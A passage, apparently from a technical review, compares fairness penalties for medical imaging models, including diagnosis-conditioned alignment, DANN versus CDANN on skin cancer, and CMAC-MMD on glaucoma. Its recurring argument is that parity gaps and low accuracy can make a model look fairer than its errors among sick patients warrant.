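### Taking the diagnosis into account

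The argument about unequal errors suggests a different penalty, which compares groups only among patients with the same diagnosis $y$:

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{a}W_\epsilon(\mathcal{D}_{y},\mathcal{D}_{a,y})$$

If the distributions are those of the diagnostic score, reducing every distance to zero gives equalized odds. However, training then needs diagnosis labels and has to divide small groups again, into sick and healthy. Even before that division, only about 120 of the 7,000 training scans are from Spanish speakers.

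*FairMed-VLM* presents a method of this kind. Part of its training objective, "label-conditioned moment alignment", makes summary statistics such as averages more alike across groups among patients with the same label. Across six medical imaging benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.3% and the average parity gap fell from 14.2% to 6.2%. These figures are encouraging, but the parity gap is the wrong measure of success for a penalty that conditions on the diagnosis. The abstract doesn't report missed diagnoses or false alarms by group. The method also uses balanced sampling and instruction tuning, so the improvement isn't due to the conditional penalty alone.

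A comparison in Zhang and colleagues' study comes closer to isolating the effect of conditioning. They trained models to recognise skin cancer in 10,015 images, where the share of malignant cases ranged from 6.3% among women aged 40 or under to 37.7% among men over 60. One baseline, DANN, trains the model against a classifier that predicts the patient's group. Another, CDANN, is a conditional version that also takes the diagnosis into account.

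| | AUC | Parity gap | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DANN | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| CDANN | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

As the theory predicts, the unconditional method improved parity more, while the conditional method improved results more for sick patients in the worst-served group. The evidence is limited, however, because the test set has only 8 malignant cases among the youngest men and 13 among the youngest women.

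Zhang and colleagues' own method, CMAC-MMD, equalises a margin across demographic groups. The margin is the difference between an image's similarity to its own text and its similarity to the closest other text in the batch. They argue that FairCLIP fails because it makes the vectors alike without controlling the decision. FairCLIP's penalty applies to scores, not vectors, but they are right that it doesn't control the decision. A margin is closer to a decision because it compares a correct text with an incorrect one. But CMAC-MMD pools sick and healthy patients instead of conditioning on the diagnosis, so in principle the errors among the sick can remain unequal.

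On glaucoma, they report that CMAC-MMD raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.72 and narrowed the largest gap in true-positive rate from 41 to 31 points. Their counts of missed cases, however, show the gap growing slightly, from 30 to 32 points. The model with ordinary training detected 5% of cases in the worst-served group and 35% in the best-served one, while CMAC-MMD detected 8% and 40%. Detection improved in every group, but CMAC-MMD still missed 521 of the 721 patients with glaucoma, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

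Low accuracy can also make a model look fair. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups by 69%, but overall accuracy was 53.15%. If the choice is between glaucoma and no glaucoma, a coin flip would be right half the time in every group.
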